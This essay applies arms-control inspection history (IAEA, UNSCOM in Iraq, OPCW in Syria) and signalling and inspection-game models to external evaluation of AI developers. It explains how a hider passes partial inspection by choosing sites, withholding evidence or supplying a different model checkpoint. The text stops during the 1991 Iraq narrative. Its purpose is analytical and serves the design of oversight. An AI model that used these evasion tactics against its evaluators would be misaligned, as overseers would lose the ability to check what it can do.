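# Why actors with hidden aims accept partial inspection: arms-control cases and the testing of AI developers

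## What partial inspection is and what it can show

In arms-control inspection, outsiders check whether a state is keeping a promise about its weapons. The state declares what it holds, inspectors go and look, and other governments decide how far to believe the declaration. The inspection agreement, which the inspected state usually helps draft, nearly always limits which sites the inspectors may enter, which objects they may examine, when they may come or what methods they may use. Inspection limited in any of these ways is partial inspection. Several governments have let inspectors in while breaking their promises, even though they had an obvious reason to keep them out altogether.

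Three organisations carried out the inspections in the best-known cases. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, uses accounting, monitoring and inspection, together called safeguards, to check that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons. The UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them, according to the OPCW's *Three Types of Inspections*.

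Iraq accepted inspection in April 1991 and twelve days later falsely declared that it had no biological weapons programme, according to the chronology in the United Nations' *UNSCOM*. North Korea reported its nuclear material in 1992 and then refused inspectors access to two sites relevant to whether the report was complete, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and inspectors were still finding undeclared chemical weapons there in May 2026, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Each of these governments was a hider, meaning an actor that accepts inspection while concealing something the inspectors are looking for. Whether accepting inspection was reckless or shrewd depends on how much a partial inspection can reveal.

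### From declaration to report

An inspection starts with a declaration, the inspected party's own account of its materials, sites and activities. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard nuclear agreement for states without nuclear weapons, the first declaration is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The IAEA builds an inventory for the whole country from this first declaration and updates it from later reports (IAEA, 2022).

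The state has a say in which inspectors get access, since the IAEA may send only people the state has agreed to. It also normally knows when they will come. The standard agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice for a routine inspection of a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice elsewhere, though the agency may make some routine inspections unannounced.

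On site, the inspectors count and weigh items, point radiation detectors at sealed containers to estimate the contents, and take small samples for laboratories to analyse. They may also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, because microscopic particles can reveal undeclared work. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras. In 2025, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

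Inspectors can expose a lie by comparing a state's declarations with other evidence. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens this to auditing a bank. The inspector compares the plant's records with the state's reports, and both with the material actually present. The figures never agree perfectly, because every instrument has some error, so the agency checks whether a gap is larger than measurement error can explain. At a plant that processes material in bulk, an operator can therefore take a quantity small enough to fall within the expected error, without falsifying any records. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* describes further checks of declarations against technical literature, operators' publications and information that other states volunteer.

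The last step is reporting. The IAEA writes to the inspected state, usually within 60 days of an inspection, and its Director General reports once a year to the Board of Governors, on which member states sit. UNSCOM's chairman reported to the Security Council.

### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a state declares one store containing 100 canisters, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium, and the inspectors want to know whether anyone has emptied enough of them to obtain 8 kilograms. Opening all 100 would take too long. The IAEA uses a formula for how many to check:

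n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

N is the number of canisters on the list, here 100. D is the smallest number of canisters a thief would have to empty, here 8 ÷ 2 = 4. β is the chance of missing the theft that inspectors will tolerate, say 10 percent. With these values, inspectors need to choose 44 canisters at random and measure them accurately to have at least a 90 percent chance of finding one of the four empty ones. This chance, the detection probability, rises as they open more canisters and reaches certainty at 97.

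Now suppose that all 100 declared canisters are full, but the state keeps four undeclared ones in a cellar across the road. Whether the inspectors open 44 canisters or all 100, they have no chance of finding those four, because they sample only from the N canisters the state declared.

The first check tests correctness, or whether what the state declared is true, while the cellar is a matter of completeness, or whether the state declared everything it should have. An inspection can establish correctness almost perfectly without revealing anything more about completeness. Routine chemical inspections also tend to focus on correctness. UK government guidance (2016) describes the aim of an OPCW visit to an industrial plant as essentially to verify the accuracy of the site's declaration.

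The example makes inspection look harder than it is in one respect, because producing plutonium leaves evidence. A state has to run a reactor and dissolve the spent fuel in acid, and both operations leave waste whose composition has to fit the declared output. North Korea's did not fit, which suggested that it had plutonium it had not declared. Inspectors can therefore partly check whether a declaration is complete by looking for things that the declared activities fail to explain. But they need samples, operating records and access to undeclared places, and the state controls much of that. According to an IAEA discussion of the problem, the agency cannot deal with it effectively without "a high level of co-operation with the State". This is an inconvenience for an honest state, but it also means that inspectors must ask a state that is hiding plutonium to help them discover it.

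The IAEA makes this distinction in its own conclusions. For 2024 it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states. Another 61 states had accepted the same agreements, including an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more locations. For these it concluded only that *declared* material had stayed in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed. This narrower conclusion is not an accusation. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the figures from the following year's report as 75 and 63.

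An incomplete declaration does not prove an intention to deceive, because records burn and officials die or flee. In May 2026, after more than twelve years of work on Syria's chemical weapons declaration, the OPCW (2026) still could not regard it as accurate and complete. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reported that a new government was by then helping with the search, and that even its ambassador to the OPCW doubted that anyone would ever produce a fully accurate declaration.

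### The four choices that limit an inspection

How partial an inspection is depends on what the inspected party shows, where inspectors may look, when they may come, and who reports the result.

Nuclear safeguards contain examples of the first three. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers each choose which facilities to offer for inspection, and the IAEA picks from that list. Comprehensive agreements cover far more, including all nuclear material in peaceful use, whether declared or not, but routine inspectors may go only to "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed beforehand. The notice period governs timing. A day's notice is long enough to move a canister, but probably too short to clean every particle from a processing plant.

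The fourth choice matters because a finding that nobody hears of has little effect. In safeguards, the inspecting body writes the report and the inspected state cannot edit it. In other arrangements, the inspected party might commission the report, approve the text, or decide whether anyone outside sees it.

A state's request to limit an inspection is weak evidence of a hidden aim, because states also have legitimate reasons for wanting limits. A uranium enrichment plant contains designs that would help another country build a bomb, and it may also contain a company's trade secrets. Safeguards rules allow for "managed access", under which a state can shield sensitive details as long as inspectors can still do what they need to rule out undeclared material and activities.

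An inspection can be partial because of its terms or because of how the inspected party behaves once the inspectors are inside. UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq illustrate the second case. An exchange of letters in May 1991 gave the United Nations the right to move around Iraq without notice, enter any site above or below ground, copy any relevant record, conduct interviews and take samples out of the country. These terms left Iraq almost none of the four choices, but it still withheld the full disclosure that the Security Council had demanded, and UNSCOM had sent more than 250 inspection missions by the end of 1998.

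### What acceptance tells an observer

Suppose two governments are each offered an inspection of their listed store, and one is honest while the other has four canisters hidden in a cellar elsewhere. Both would give up some staff time and privacy. The honest government would also run a small risk of a false alarm, an adverse finding against an actor that is hiding nothing prohibited. The hider's risk is hardly greater, because the inspectors won't search the cellar, so both governments accept.

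An actor with hidden aims mimics an honest one by accepting partial inspection. Game theorists call the outcome pooling when both kinds of actor behave alike. An observer who sees a government accept then learns nothing about which kind it is.

If the terms instead let inspectors enter any building in the district without warning, the honest government loses more privacy and little else. The hider now faces a real chance of exposure, and if exposure would hurt it more than refusal, it refuses. This outcome is called separating, because the two kinds of government behave differently and so reveal which kind they are. Acceptance is then a costly signal, an act that reveals intent because an actor with other intentions would lose too much by doing it. The chance of exposure needed for this depends on what each side stands to gain and lose, and refusing can also do serious harm to the government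 that refuses, as Syria's choice in 2013 suggests. A hider may also accept the broad terms and then obstruct the inspectors, as Iraq did.

So an observer learns little from the mere fact that a state has let inspectors in. The observer also needs to know the terms of the inspection, and whether a state with something to hide could have accepted them.

### External testing of AI models

The same question arises in AI development, a field with no weapons inspectorate. An AI model of the kind used in chatbots is a file containing an enormous set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step, first so that the model predicts text well, and later so that it follows instructions, works through problems and declines certain requests. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Checkpoints from the same training run can behave quite differently.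 For example, an earlier one may answer a request that a later one refuses. The developer's staff test some checkpoints, choose one, usually add filters that block harmful requests or answers, and release the result. Developers update models after release, and some models never leave the company.

External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. Examples include the UK government's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. Much of their work is testing for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. The evaluator gives the model tasks, scores the answers and judges what the model could do if misused.

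How much an evaluator can learn depends on its access level, meaning how deeply it can examine the system. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the replies, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access opens the whole system and also lets the evaluator train the model further to see what it can do. They separately consider what the developer tells the evaluator about training data, safeguards and its own test results, and how long the evaluator gets. In January 2026, they found that evaluators were often restricted to black-box access, with information they frequently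 could not verify and days rather than weeks to work. An evaluator with no access before release must test the commercial product, whose filters can hide what the underlying model can do.

The same four choices apply fairly well to AI testing. A developer can decide which checkpoint to give evaluators and with which filters, how much of its internals they may examine, how long before release they may start, and what they may publish. As with the cellar, an evaluator could test the supplied checkpoint flawlessly and learn nothing about a different one that the company runs internally.

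Other parts of the analogy are weaker. Plutonium has mass and leaves particles that a cloth can pick up, whereas anyone with the right permissions can copy or delete a checkpoint and leave far less behind. The sampling formula needs a list of items to draw from, and nobody has a list of everything a model might do. States without nuclear weapons that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards, while AI companies often submit to outside testing that no law requires. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what that means in practice.

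The comparison between arms control and AI testing is about how inspections are designed, and it does not imply that any developer is hiding something. Even a developer with nothing to hide has reason to fear that an evaluator will leak trade secrets or a way to bypass its filters, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and practices from other industries can probably solve most of these problems. Until such measures are routine, a cautious developer and a dishonest one can ask for the same restrictions and give the same reasons.

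## When accepting inspection reveals intent

If a cautious party and a dishonest one can ask for the same restrictions, an observer needs to know how demanding an inspection must be before only honest parties would agree to it. A small model gives a rough answer by treating letting inspectors in as a bet, which the party wins if they find nothing wrong and loses if they report a violation. The examples use a government, but the arithmetic would be the same for a company.

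### The odds at which a government accepts

An actor that passes an inspection gains a benefit B, such as trade, relief from sanctions or a better reputation. Hosting the inspectors means losing c in staff time and privacy, whatever they conclude. The actor loses L if the finding is adverse, and r if it refuses the inspection. All four quantities are in the same arbitrary units.

Let q be the chance that the inspection ends in an adverse finding. A government that accepts gains B with probability 1 − q, loses L with probability q, and pays c either way. It accepts if this is better on average than refusing:

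(1 − q)B − qL − c > −r

Multiplying out the bracket and moving everything that contains q to the right gives

B − c + r > q(B + L)

and dividing by B + L gives the highest chance of an adverse finding that the government will tolerate:

p* = (B − c + r) / (B + L)

Nothing in this formula depends on whether the government is honest. What differs is q. For an honest government, q is the false-alarm rate f. For a hider, it is the detection probability p. The honest government accepts if f is below p*, and the hider refuses if p is above it, so acceptance separates them when

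f < p* < p

If f and p are both below p*, everyone accepts, and if both are above it, everyone refuses. Either way the outcome is pooling.

If B = 10, L = 10, c = 1 and r = 0, then p* is 9/20, or 0.45. In one case, the inspectors would catch a hider 60 percent of the time and wrongly accuse an honest government 5 percent of the time. The honest government can expect to gain 8 units by accepting, while the hider can expect to lose 3, so only the honest one accepts. If the inspectors would catch a hider only 30 percent of the time, the hider can expect to gain 3 units and accepts too.

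Accepting inspection reveals intent mainly because of the loss L, which either kind of government could suffer but a hider expects to suffer far more often. The hosting cost c is the same for both. Raising c lowers p* for both and may lead a hider whose odds were already poor to refuse, but if inspectors accused honest governments as often as hiders, no hosting cost could separate the two. A high hosting cost therefore doesn't by itself make an inspection revealing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which adapts signalling games by the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell to states that want to show restraint with powerful AI, treats sunk costs and tying hands as separate mechanisms. A signaller bears a sunk cost whatever it does next, whereas it ties its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. Letting inspectors in is mostly a signal of the second kind.

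Suppose other governments threaten sanctions against anyone who refuses, so that r rises from 0 to 6. The threshold rises to 15/20, or 0.75. The hider who faced a 60 percent chance of detection, and who would have refused before, now accepts. Pressure can therefore get inspectors in while making a government's acceptance weaker evidence of its intent. Pressure may still be worthwhile, because inspectors who get in may find something, but an observer should give a government less credit for accepting inspection when refusal would have brought heavy sanctions.

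### What the hider stands to lose

So far the hider has been gambling only with the benefit and the penalty. It also has the programme itself to think about. Suppose the programme is worth V, and that the government keeps it by refusing or by passing, and loses it only if the inspectors find it. Accepting is then worth (1 − p)(B + V) − pL − c to the hider, and refusing is worth V − r. When we set the value of accepting above the value of refusing, V cancels everywhere except in the term multiplied by p:

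B − c + r > p(B + L + V)

The hider's threshold therefore falls to (B − c + r)/(B + L + V), while the honest government's does not change. With V = 10, the hider's threshold falls from 0.45 to 0.30 without pressure and from 0.75 to 0.50 with pressure. A government with a more valuable secret is less willing to risk it, which makes hiders easier to distinguish from honest governments.

This assumes that the hider keeps its programme if it refuses. If refusal would lead to air strikes that destroyed the programme, refusing is worth only −r, and the threshold becomes (B − c + r + V)/(B + L + V). With r = 6 and V = 10, that is 25/30, or about 0.83. A threat to destroy the programme therefore gives the hider more reason to accept inspection and risk being caught.

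A hider could instead destroy the programme and then pass inspection honestly. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses a related choice, whether a state already subject to inspection should break the rules. Without false alarms, violation is no longer worthwhile once the detection probability exceeds d/(b + d), where d is the gain from an undetected violation and b the loss from a detected one. In the units used here, a hider who escapes detection gains V, and one who is caught loses the 10 units of benefit and incurs the 10-unit penalty. Hiding therefore beats disarming only if the detection probability p is below V/(V + 20).

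Together with the acceptance threshold, this means that when r = 6, accepting inspection while hiding the programme can be the government's best choice only if p is below about 0.43. Above that, the government would do better to disarm or to refuse inspection. The limit is this high only for a programme worth about 15, and it is lower for programmes worth more or less.

But the hider may be unable to disarm in time. The violation may be in the past, or the evidence may be embedded in the walls of a building. The following examples assume such a hider. A V of zero then means that the hider has no further use for the programme but would still be incriminated by it.

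### Who chooses the locations

The detection probability depends heavily on who decides where the inspectors go. Take a country with 130 relevant locations, five of which hide material, and suppose the inspectors can visit 20 and will recognise the material if they reach it. If they choose the 20 at random, the chance that a particular hiding place escapes is 110/130. Given that it does, the chance that the next one also escapes is 109/129, and so on. The chance that all five escape is

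110/130 × 109/129 × 108/128 × 107/127 × 106/126 ≈ 0.43

so p is about 0.57. If the hider chooses the 20 locations, it will choose from the 125 clean ones, and p is zero. The inspectors make the same number of visits and may work just as carefully in both cases.

With random choice, whether a hider accepts depends on the stakes:

| Cost of refusing (r) | Value of the programme (V) | Hider's threshold | Hider's choice when p is about 0.57 |
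|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | Refuses |
| 6 | 0 | 0.75 | Accepts |
| 0 | 10 | 0.30 | Refuses |
| 6 | 10 | 0.50 | Refuses |

If the hider chooses the locations, it accepts in every row.

Suppose that 100 governments accept inspection, that 50 of them are hiders, and that there are no false alarms. An observer who cannot tell them apart starts by giving each a 0.50 probability of being honest. If the locations are chosen at random, all 50 honest governments and about 21 hiders get a clean result, so a clean result raises that probability to 50/71, or about 0.70. If the governments choose the locations, all 100 get a clean result, and the probability stays at 0.50.

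These figures hold only if hiders accept inspection. In the table's first row they refuse, so the observer can conclude that a government is honest as soon as it agrees, before any visit. The prospect of visits must still be real, because it is the only reason hiders refuse.

In the same example, outside pressure increases the number of locations inspectors must draw at random to make hiders refuse. With V = 0, they need 15 locations when r = 0 and 31 when r = 6. If they have staff for only 20, the inspection would separate the two kinds of government without the pressure but not with it.

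A hider needs only the right to exclude five locations, even if inspectors then search all of the other 125. With only four exclusions, one hiding place remains among 126 locations, and a random draw of 20 has about a 16 percent chance of including it, well below every threshold in the table. An observer therefore learns almost nothing about p from hearing that inspectors had access to 96 percent of a country's sites, unless it is clear who picked the other 4 percent.

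*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits of AI companies at several levels of assurance. It states that in one kind of audit, the auditors assume that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Such an audit may find a good deal of carelessness in an honest company, but its result can't be evidence that the company is honest, because the auditors assumed that at the start.

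Random checks can fail in a less obvious way when the people most worth checking can see them coming. Avenhaus works out how often Munich's transport authority should check passengers' tickets. The fraction that leaves a passenger indifferent between paying and dodging is the fare divided by the fine, so a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60 would require checking one passenger in twenty. Munich's actual figures came close to satisfying the formula, yet the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets.

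### How ready inspectors should be to raise an alarm

Inspectors can usually catch more hiders by treating weaker evidence as a violation, but they will also accuse more honest governments. Suppose a stricter rule raises p, the chance of catching a hider, from 0.40 to 0.60, and f, the chance of accusing an honest government, from 0.02 to 0.15. If hiders refuse inspection once p exceeds a threshold p* of 0.45, the stricter rule is worth adopting, because the hider who would have accepted now refuses and the honest government still accepts.

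*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) proves a related result for a game in which a sender may lie and a detector sometimes catches the lie. Detectors that prioritize catching lies encourage more honest behaviour than detectors that prioritize avoiding false alarms. In the acceptance model, inspection can only be so strict, because f has to stay below p*. If the rule were so strict that honest governments expected to fail, they would stay out too.

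Avenhaus adds that inspectors need to bind themselves in advance. If they can decide each time whether to verify, and false alarms harm them too, they have no reason to inspect a state they are sure is honest. But a state that expects no inspection has a reason to cheat, so there is no stable outcome in which the state always obeys the rules. If the inspectors instead always verify, and credibly announce beforehand how readily they will raise an alarm, they can choose an alarm rate at which the state obeys. Terms that let inspectors skip visits can therefore weaken the inspection even when the inspected side didn't ask for them.

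### Silence and selected evidence

Inspectors also rely on the inspected party for documents and test results, and that party can leave out the most damaging ones. Economists have studied the same problem in markets.

Suppose a company is worth 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 million dollars, with equal probability, and that its managers know the figure and can prove it. If they say nothing, investors might value the company at the average, 50. But then managers of companies worth 70 or 90 will publish the proof. Investors now expect a silent company to be worth 30 on average, so managers of companies worth 50 publish too. The average for silent companies falls to 20, and managers of companies worth 30 publish. Only managers of companies worth 10 have nothing to gain by publishing, so investors can infer that a silent company is worth 10.

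Economists call this unravelling. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces it to separate papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, and says it requires that the sender be able to prove any true claim. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) gives the example of a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace costs less to own over its lifetime. By the logic of unravelling, a sensible buyer asks what the salesman could have shown but didn't. By the same logic, refusing to open a site to inspectors amounts to a confession.

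The argument fails when observers can't tell whether there was anything to disclose. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye gave the reason in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). He wanted to explain why managers hold back facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price without changing the company's future earnings. In his model, some managers have no evidence and can't prove that they have none, so a manager with bad evidence can pretend to be one of them.

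To see how much protection this gives, take 100 companies of the kind just described, and suppose that half of the management teams have no evidence about their company's value. Suppose also that managers who can prove a value of 10 or 30 stay silent. The silent group then contains 50 companies whose managers have no evidence, worth 50 on average, and 20 whose managers are withholding bad news, worth 20 on average. Investors therefore value a silent company at about 41. Managers who can prove a value of 30 stay silent, those who can prove 50 publish, and the unravelling stops there. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) reaches the same general conclusion, that investors' uncertainty about what managers know leads to partial disclosure.

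As with Dye's managers, outsiders often cannot tell whether an inspected government is withholding information or doesn't have it. A government that says it kept no records of destroying its old weapons may be lying or telling the truth. Iraq, for example, could not prove in the 1990s that it had disarmed. Treating every gap in the evidence as proof of guilt would wrong some honest governments, but excusing every gap would give dishonest ones an easy way to hide weapons.

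Choosing which evidence to show is a milder form of silence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes a model by Hyun Song Shin in which the evidence is a set of good and bad signals and the sender may disclose any subset. A government does this when it chooses 20 clean locations out of 130 for inspection. To allow for the selection, an observer must know how the government chose and that it had 130 locations to choose from. To that observer, a clean result from the 20 has no value as evidence, but a violation among them would be damning, because a competent hider should have been able to find 20 clean places. An observer who believes the country has only 25 locations will think the inspectors saw nearly everything.

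Unravelling can also work against separation, because refusing inspection brings suspicion. If every honest government accepted, a refusal would identify a government as a hider. Suppose that being identified this way carries a penalty of 6 units. In the example with V = 0, this is enough to make hiders accept a random inspection of 20 locations, so acceptance no longer separates them from honest governments. Innocent reasons for refusing reduce the suspicion, and so the penalty, but they also make a hider who refuses harder to distinguish from an honest government. The same difficulty arises when an inspected party publishes only the fact that it took part. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that announcing a review of an AI developer without publishing the findings could create a false sense of security if people took participation as evidence of adequate practices.

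### Why an honest government may keep inspectors out

Honest governments have a good reason to refuse inspections that would reveal too much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this has been the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors sent to confirm that a military base contains no prohibited weapons may also learn how to attack it. In the model above, c therefore rises with the access that inspectors get, and so does p.

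Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, one that might build weapons and one that might monitor it. The monitoring state can tolerate the weapons, attack, or build its own to match them, or the two states can make a deal. Under a deal, the inspected state must expect to be caught cheating often enough that cheating isn't worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement, and it sets a minimum level of access. The security requirement sets a maximum, above which the monitoring state would learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep its side of the bargain. A deal is possible only if some level of access meets both requirements, and sometimes none does.

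Coe and Vaynman also consider what would happen if inspection revealed only whether the state was arming. A deal would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could allow enough access to make cheating not worthwhile. Both sides would save the cost of an arms race. This is surprising because fear of cheating is the usual explanation for why arms control fails. On their account, the fear persists because the access that would dispel it is dangerous to the state.

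The danger of giving inspectors access depends on the weapon and on the state. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the plutonium or highly enriched uranium for bombs with a ban on assembling the bombs. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants, so inspectors can watch it without seeing much else. Assembly is quick and could happen at many military bases, under cover of conventional explosives testing, so inspectors would need to enter all of them. Access is also safer for a country whose press already reports on its affairs and whose relevant plants belong to civilian firms. A closed state whose army runs the plants has much more to lose, and is also the kind of state that outsiders are most likely to suspect.

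Historical evidence suggests that the security risk of inspections affects whether states accept them. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to be sure of Germany's inferiority. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which navies could count through espionage without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers likewise covered weapons that each could monitor from outside. They agreed to inspections in the rare cases when they judged the security risk mild, as in the later round of talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

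Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, since hawks on each side tended to reject whatever verification was offered. Coe and Vaynman reply that the hawks had grounds to object only because governments would not risk inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them. That seems right, though some hawks might have objected anyway.

In the acceptance model, an honest government accepts inspection only if c, the value of the secrets exposed, is below B + r − f(B + L). With B = 10, L = 10, r = 0 and a false-alarm rate f of 5 percent, the limit is 9. If the terms would expose secrets worth more than that, the honest government refuses as well as the hider, so refusal is not evidence of intent. More access therefore doesn't always make acceptance more informative. Access is useful when it raises p a good deal and c only a little, and whether such access is possible depends on what else inspectors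 would see on the way to the evidence.

A commentary in War on the Rocks applies the same trade-off to verifying AI agreements between states, where access that reassures a rival can also expose weaknesses the rival could exploit. Companies have similar commercial concerns.

### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished acts that anyone could perform from acts that reveal something about the actor in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which predates most of these models. Snyder (2000), in *Robert Jervis*, recounts that Jervis contrasted signals, which an actor can send easily, with indices, which are too hard to fake or too integral to what the actor is. A promise to disarm is a signal, while the composition of a reactor's waste is an index because it depends on how the reactor was run, which nobody can change afterward.

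Snyder equates the pair with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals, but the match isn't exact. An index that the actor can't control, such as a blush, may be informative even if it costs nothing to produce, whereas a costly signal is always a deliberate act.

Accepting an inspection can fall on either side of Jervis's distinction. When p is near zero, accepting carries little risk for a hider, so it is a weak signal, however formal the inspection. When p is above the hider's threshold, accepting is risky enough to be a strong signal. The inspectors' findings may be an index, but only if the inspected party didn't choose what they measured. A hider who steers inspectors to 20 clean locations is manipulating an index, a practice Jervis also studied. Each measurement is genuine, but the choice of locations creates a false impression.

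### Divided governments, wrong guesses and repeated visits

The model has a single decision-maker who knows everything and bears all the consequences, but in real governments both are spread across different people and agencies. A foreign minister who does not know what the army is hiding may accept, in good faith, inspection terms that a well-informed hider would refuse. Acceptance is then evidence about the minister's intentions and perhaps nobody else's. Conversely, a leader may want to comply while a weapons bureau obstructs the inspectors to protect its budget, making the government look more deceitful than its leader is.

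Governments also have to guess p, the inspectors' chance of success. Suppose a hider will accept inspection if it thinks p is below 0.45. If it guesses 0.30 when p is really 0.57, it will accept and will more likely than not be caught. A hider's acceptance therefore doesn't prove that the inspection scheme was weak, because the hider may have misjudged it. An honest government can make the opposite mistake and refuse because it greatly overestimates the risk of a false alarm.

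Observers also make mistakes. One of Jervis's main findings, in Snyder's summary, is that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see. An observer who is convinced that a government is very good at hiding things might put p at 0.10 when the true figure is 0.57. A clean result would then raise this observer's belief that the government is honest from 0.50 to only about 0.53. The government could pass a demanding inspection and get almost no credit for it, which would reduce B and weaken the government's reason to accept. The model takes B as given, but in practice B depends on how observers interpret the result.

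Repeated visits make both detection and false alarms more likely. If inspectors make three visits, each time drawing 20 locations at random from those they have not yet seen, and the hiding places do not change, the chance of finding at least one hiding place rises from 0.57 after the first visit to about 0.96 after the third. If each visit has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm passes 0.45 on the twelfth visit, so an honest government that had to pass every visit to earn B might not agree to a long series.

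Hiders can also learn from repeated visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises a game by Melvin Dresher in which an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover, and the inspected party can count the visits. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the violator scores 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for none. If the violator can't see whether the inspector has come, the inspector can hold the violator's expected gain to zero by tossing a coin to pick the period. If the violator can see, it can wait, and it can violate safely in the second period if the inspector came in the first. The inspector then does best to inspect in the first period with probability 1/3, but the violator still expects to gain 1/3. A quota of inspections that both sides can count therefore helps a hider even if every date is a surprise.

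The model treats acceptance as final, but a government may let inspectors in, collect part of the benefit, and then refuse further access when they come close to finding what it is hiding. Avenhaus considers another way to gain from delay, using a model of inspections over a year in which a violator's gain grows until inspectors detect the violation. If the gain grows by 12 units a year and the penalty for detection is 5 units, a violator who is certain to be caught still comes out ahead if detection takes more than five months. A hider who needs only a few months may therefore accept inspection even if it expects to be caught.

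## Iraq: admitting a programme piece by piece

Between 1991 and 1998, UN inspectors repeatedly caught Iraq hiding weapons or related equipment and records. By the end, Iraq's claim that it had no such weapons left was essentially true, but Iraq couldn't prove it. Historians can follow the deception unusually closely because President Saddam Hussein recorded many of his meetings with advisers, and American-led forces captured the recordings when they invaded in 2003.

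### The terms Iraq accepted

Resolution 687, which the Security Council passed on 3 April 1991, set the conditions for the ceasefire after the Gulf War. Iraq had to disclose and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. UNSCOM would check what Iraq disclosed and supervise the destruction. The IAEA would do the same for the nuclear programme.

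Iraq had strong reasons to accept. A breach of the resolution would have ended the ceasefire. The Council had also imposed trade sanctions when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and it now made lifting them depend on disarmament. Before the invasion, Iraq had imported about 70 percent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals, as the political scientist Reid Pauly notes in *Sanctions with Inspectors*. On the Council, the United States and Britain wanted complete disarmament before any sanctions relief, while France and Russia wanted to ease sanctions gradually as Iraq complied.

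Iraq at first rejected the inspection rules as infringing its sovereignty. According to Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, it agreed to them in May 1991 only under heavy pressure from the Security Council, including an implicit threat of force. Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, calls the result the most intrusive international inspection regime ever implemented. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes the resolution as coercive disarmament rather than an arms control accord. In the acceptance model, Iraq's acceptance revealed little about its intentions, because the consequences of refusal were so severe that almost any government would have accepted.

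In practice, inspectors could not make full use of their right to go anywhere without notice. They needed helicopters to reach distant sites, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice so that it could stand down its air defences. Iraqi escorts videotaped interviews, and inspectors could usually question only a few senior staff at each plant. Iraqi agents also bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, and sometimes a team arrived unannounced to find that somebody had already cleared the site.

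### Declaring only what inspectors knew

In the spring of 1991, a committee of senior Iraqi officials decided to surrender part of the arsenal, mainly the less modern weapons, and hide the rest. UNSCOM later reconstructed this decision in its final report, which the ambassadors Türk and van Walsum (1999) placed before the Security Council in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands*. Under this plan, Iraq would declare some missiles and chemical weapons, conceal its work on the nerve agent VX, and deny having an offensive biological weapons programme.

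Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, had advised declaring only what the inspectors already knew. Pauly quotes Kamel's instruction to the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration: "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already." This plan required Iraqi officials to guess what the inspectors knew, and they soon guessed wrong.

Natural uranium contains too little of the isotope needed for a bomb. Iraq had been raising the proportion with giant electromagnets, a method from the 1940s that few American photo analysts recognised. An informant helped the IAEA identify the saucer-shaped objects in the pictures. In June 1991, inspectors glimpsed the magnets on trucks heading for a barracks at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, but Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out of the barracks until the trucks had left. American satellites helped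 UNSCOM follow the trucks to Fallujah, and inspectors reached the depot there on 28 June as the trucks were driving out. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads, but the team still took photographs.

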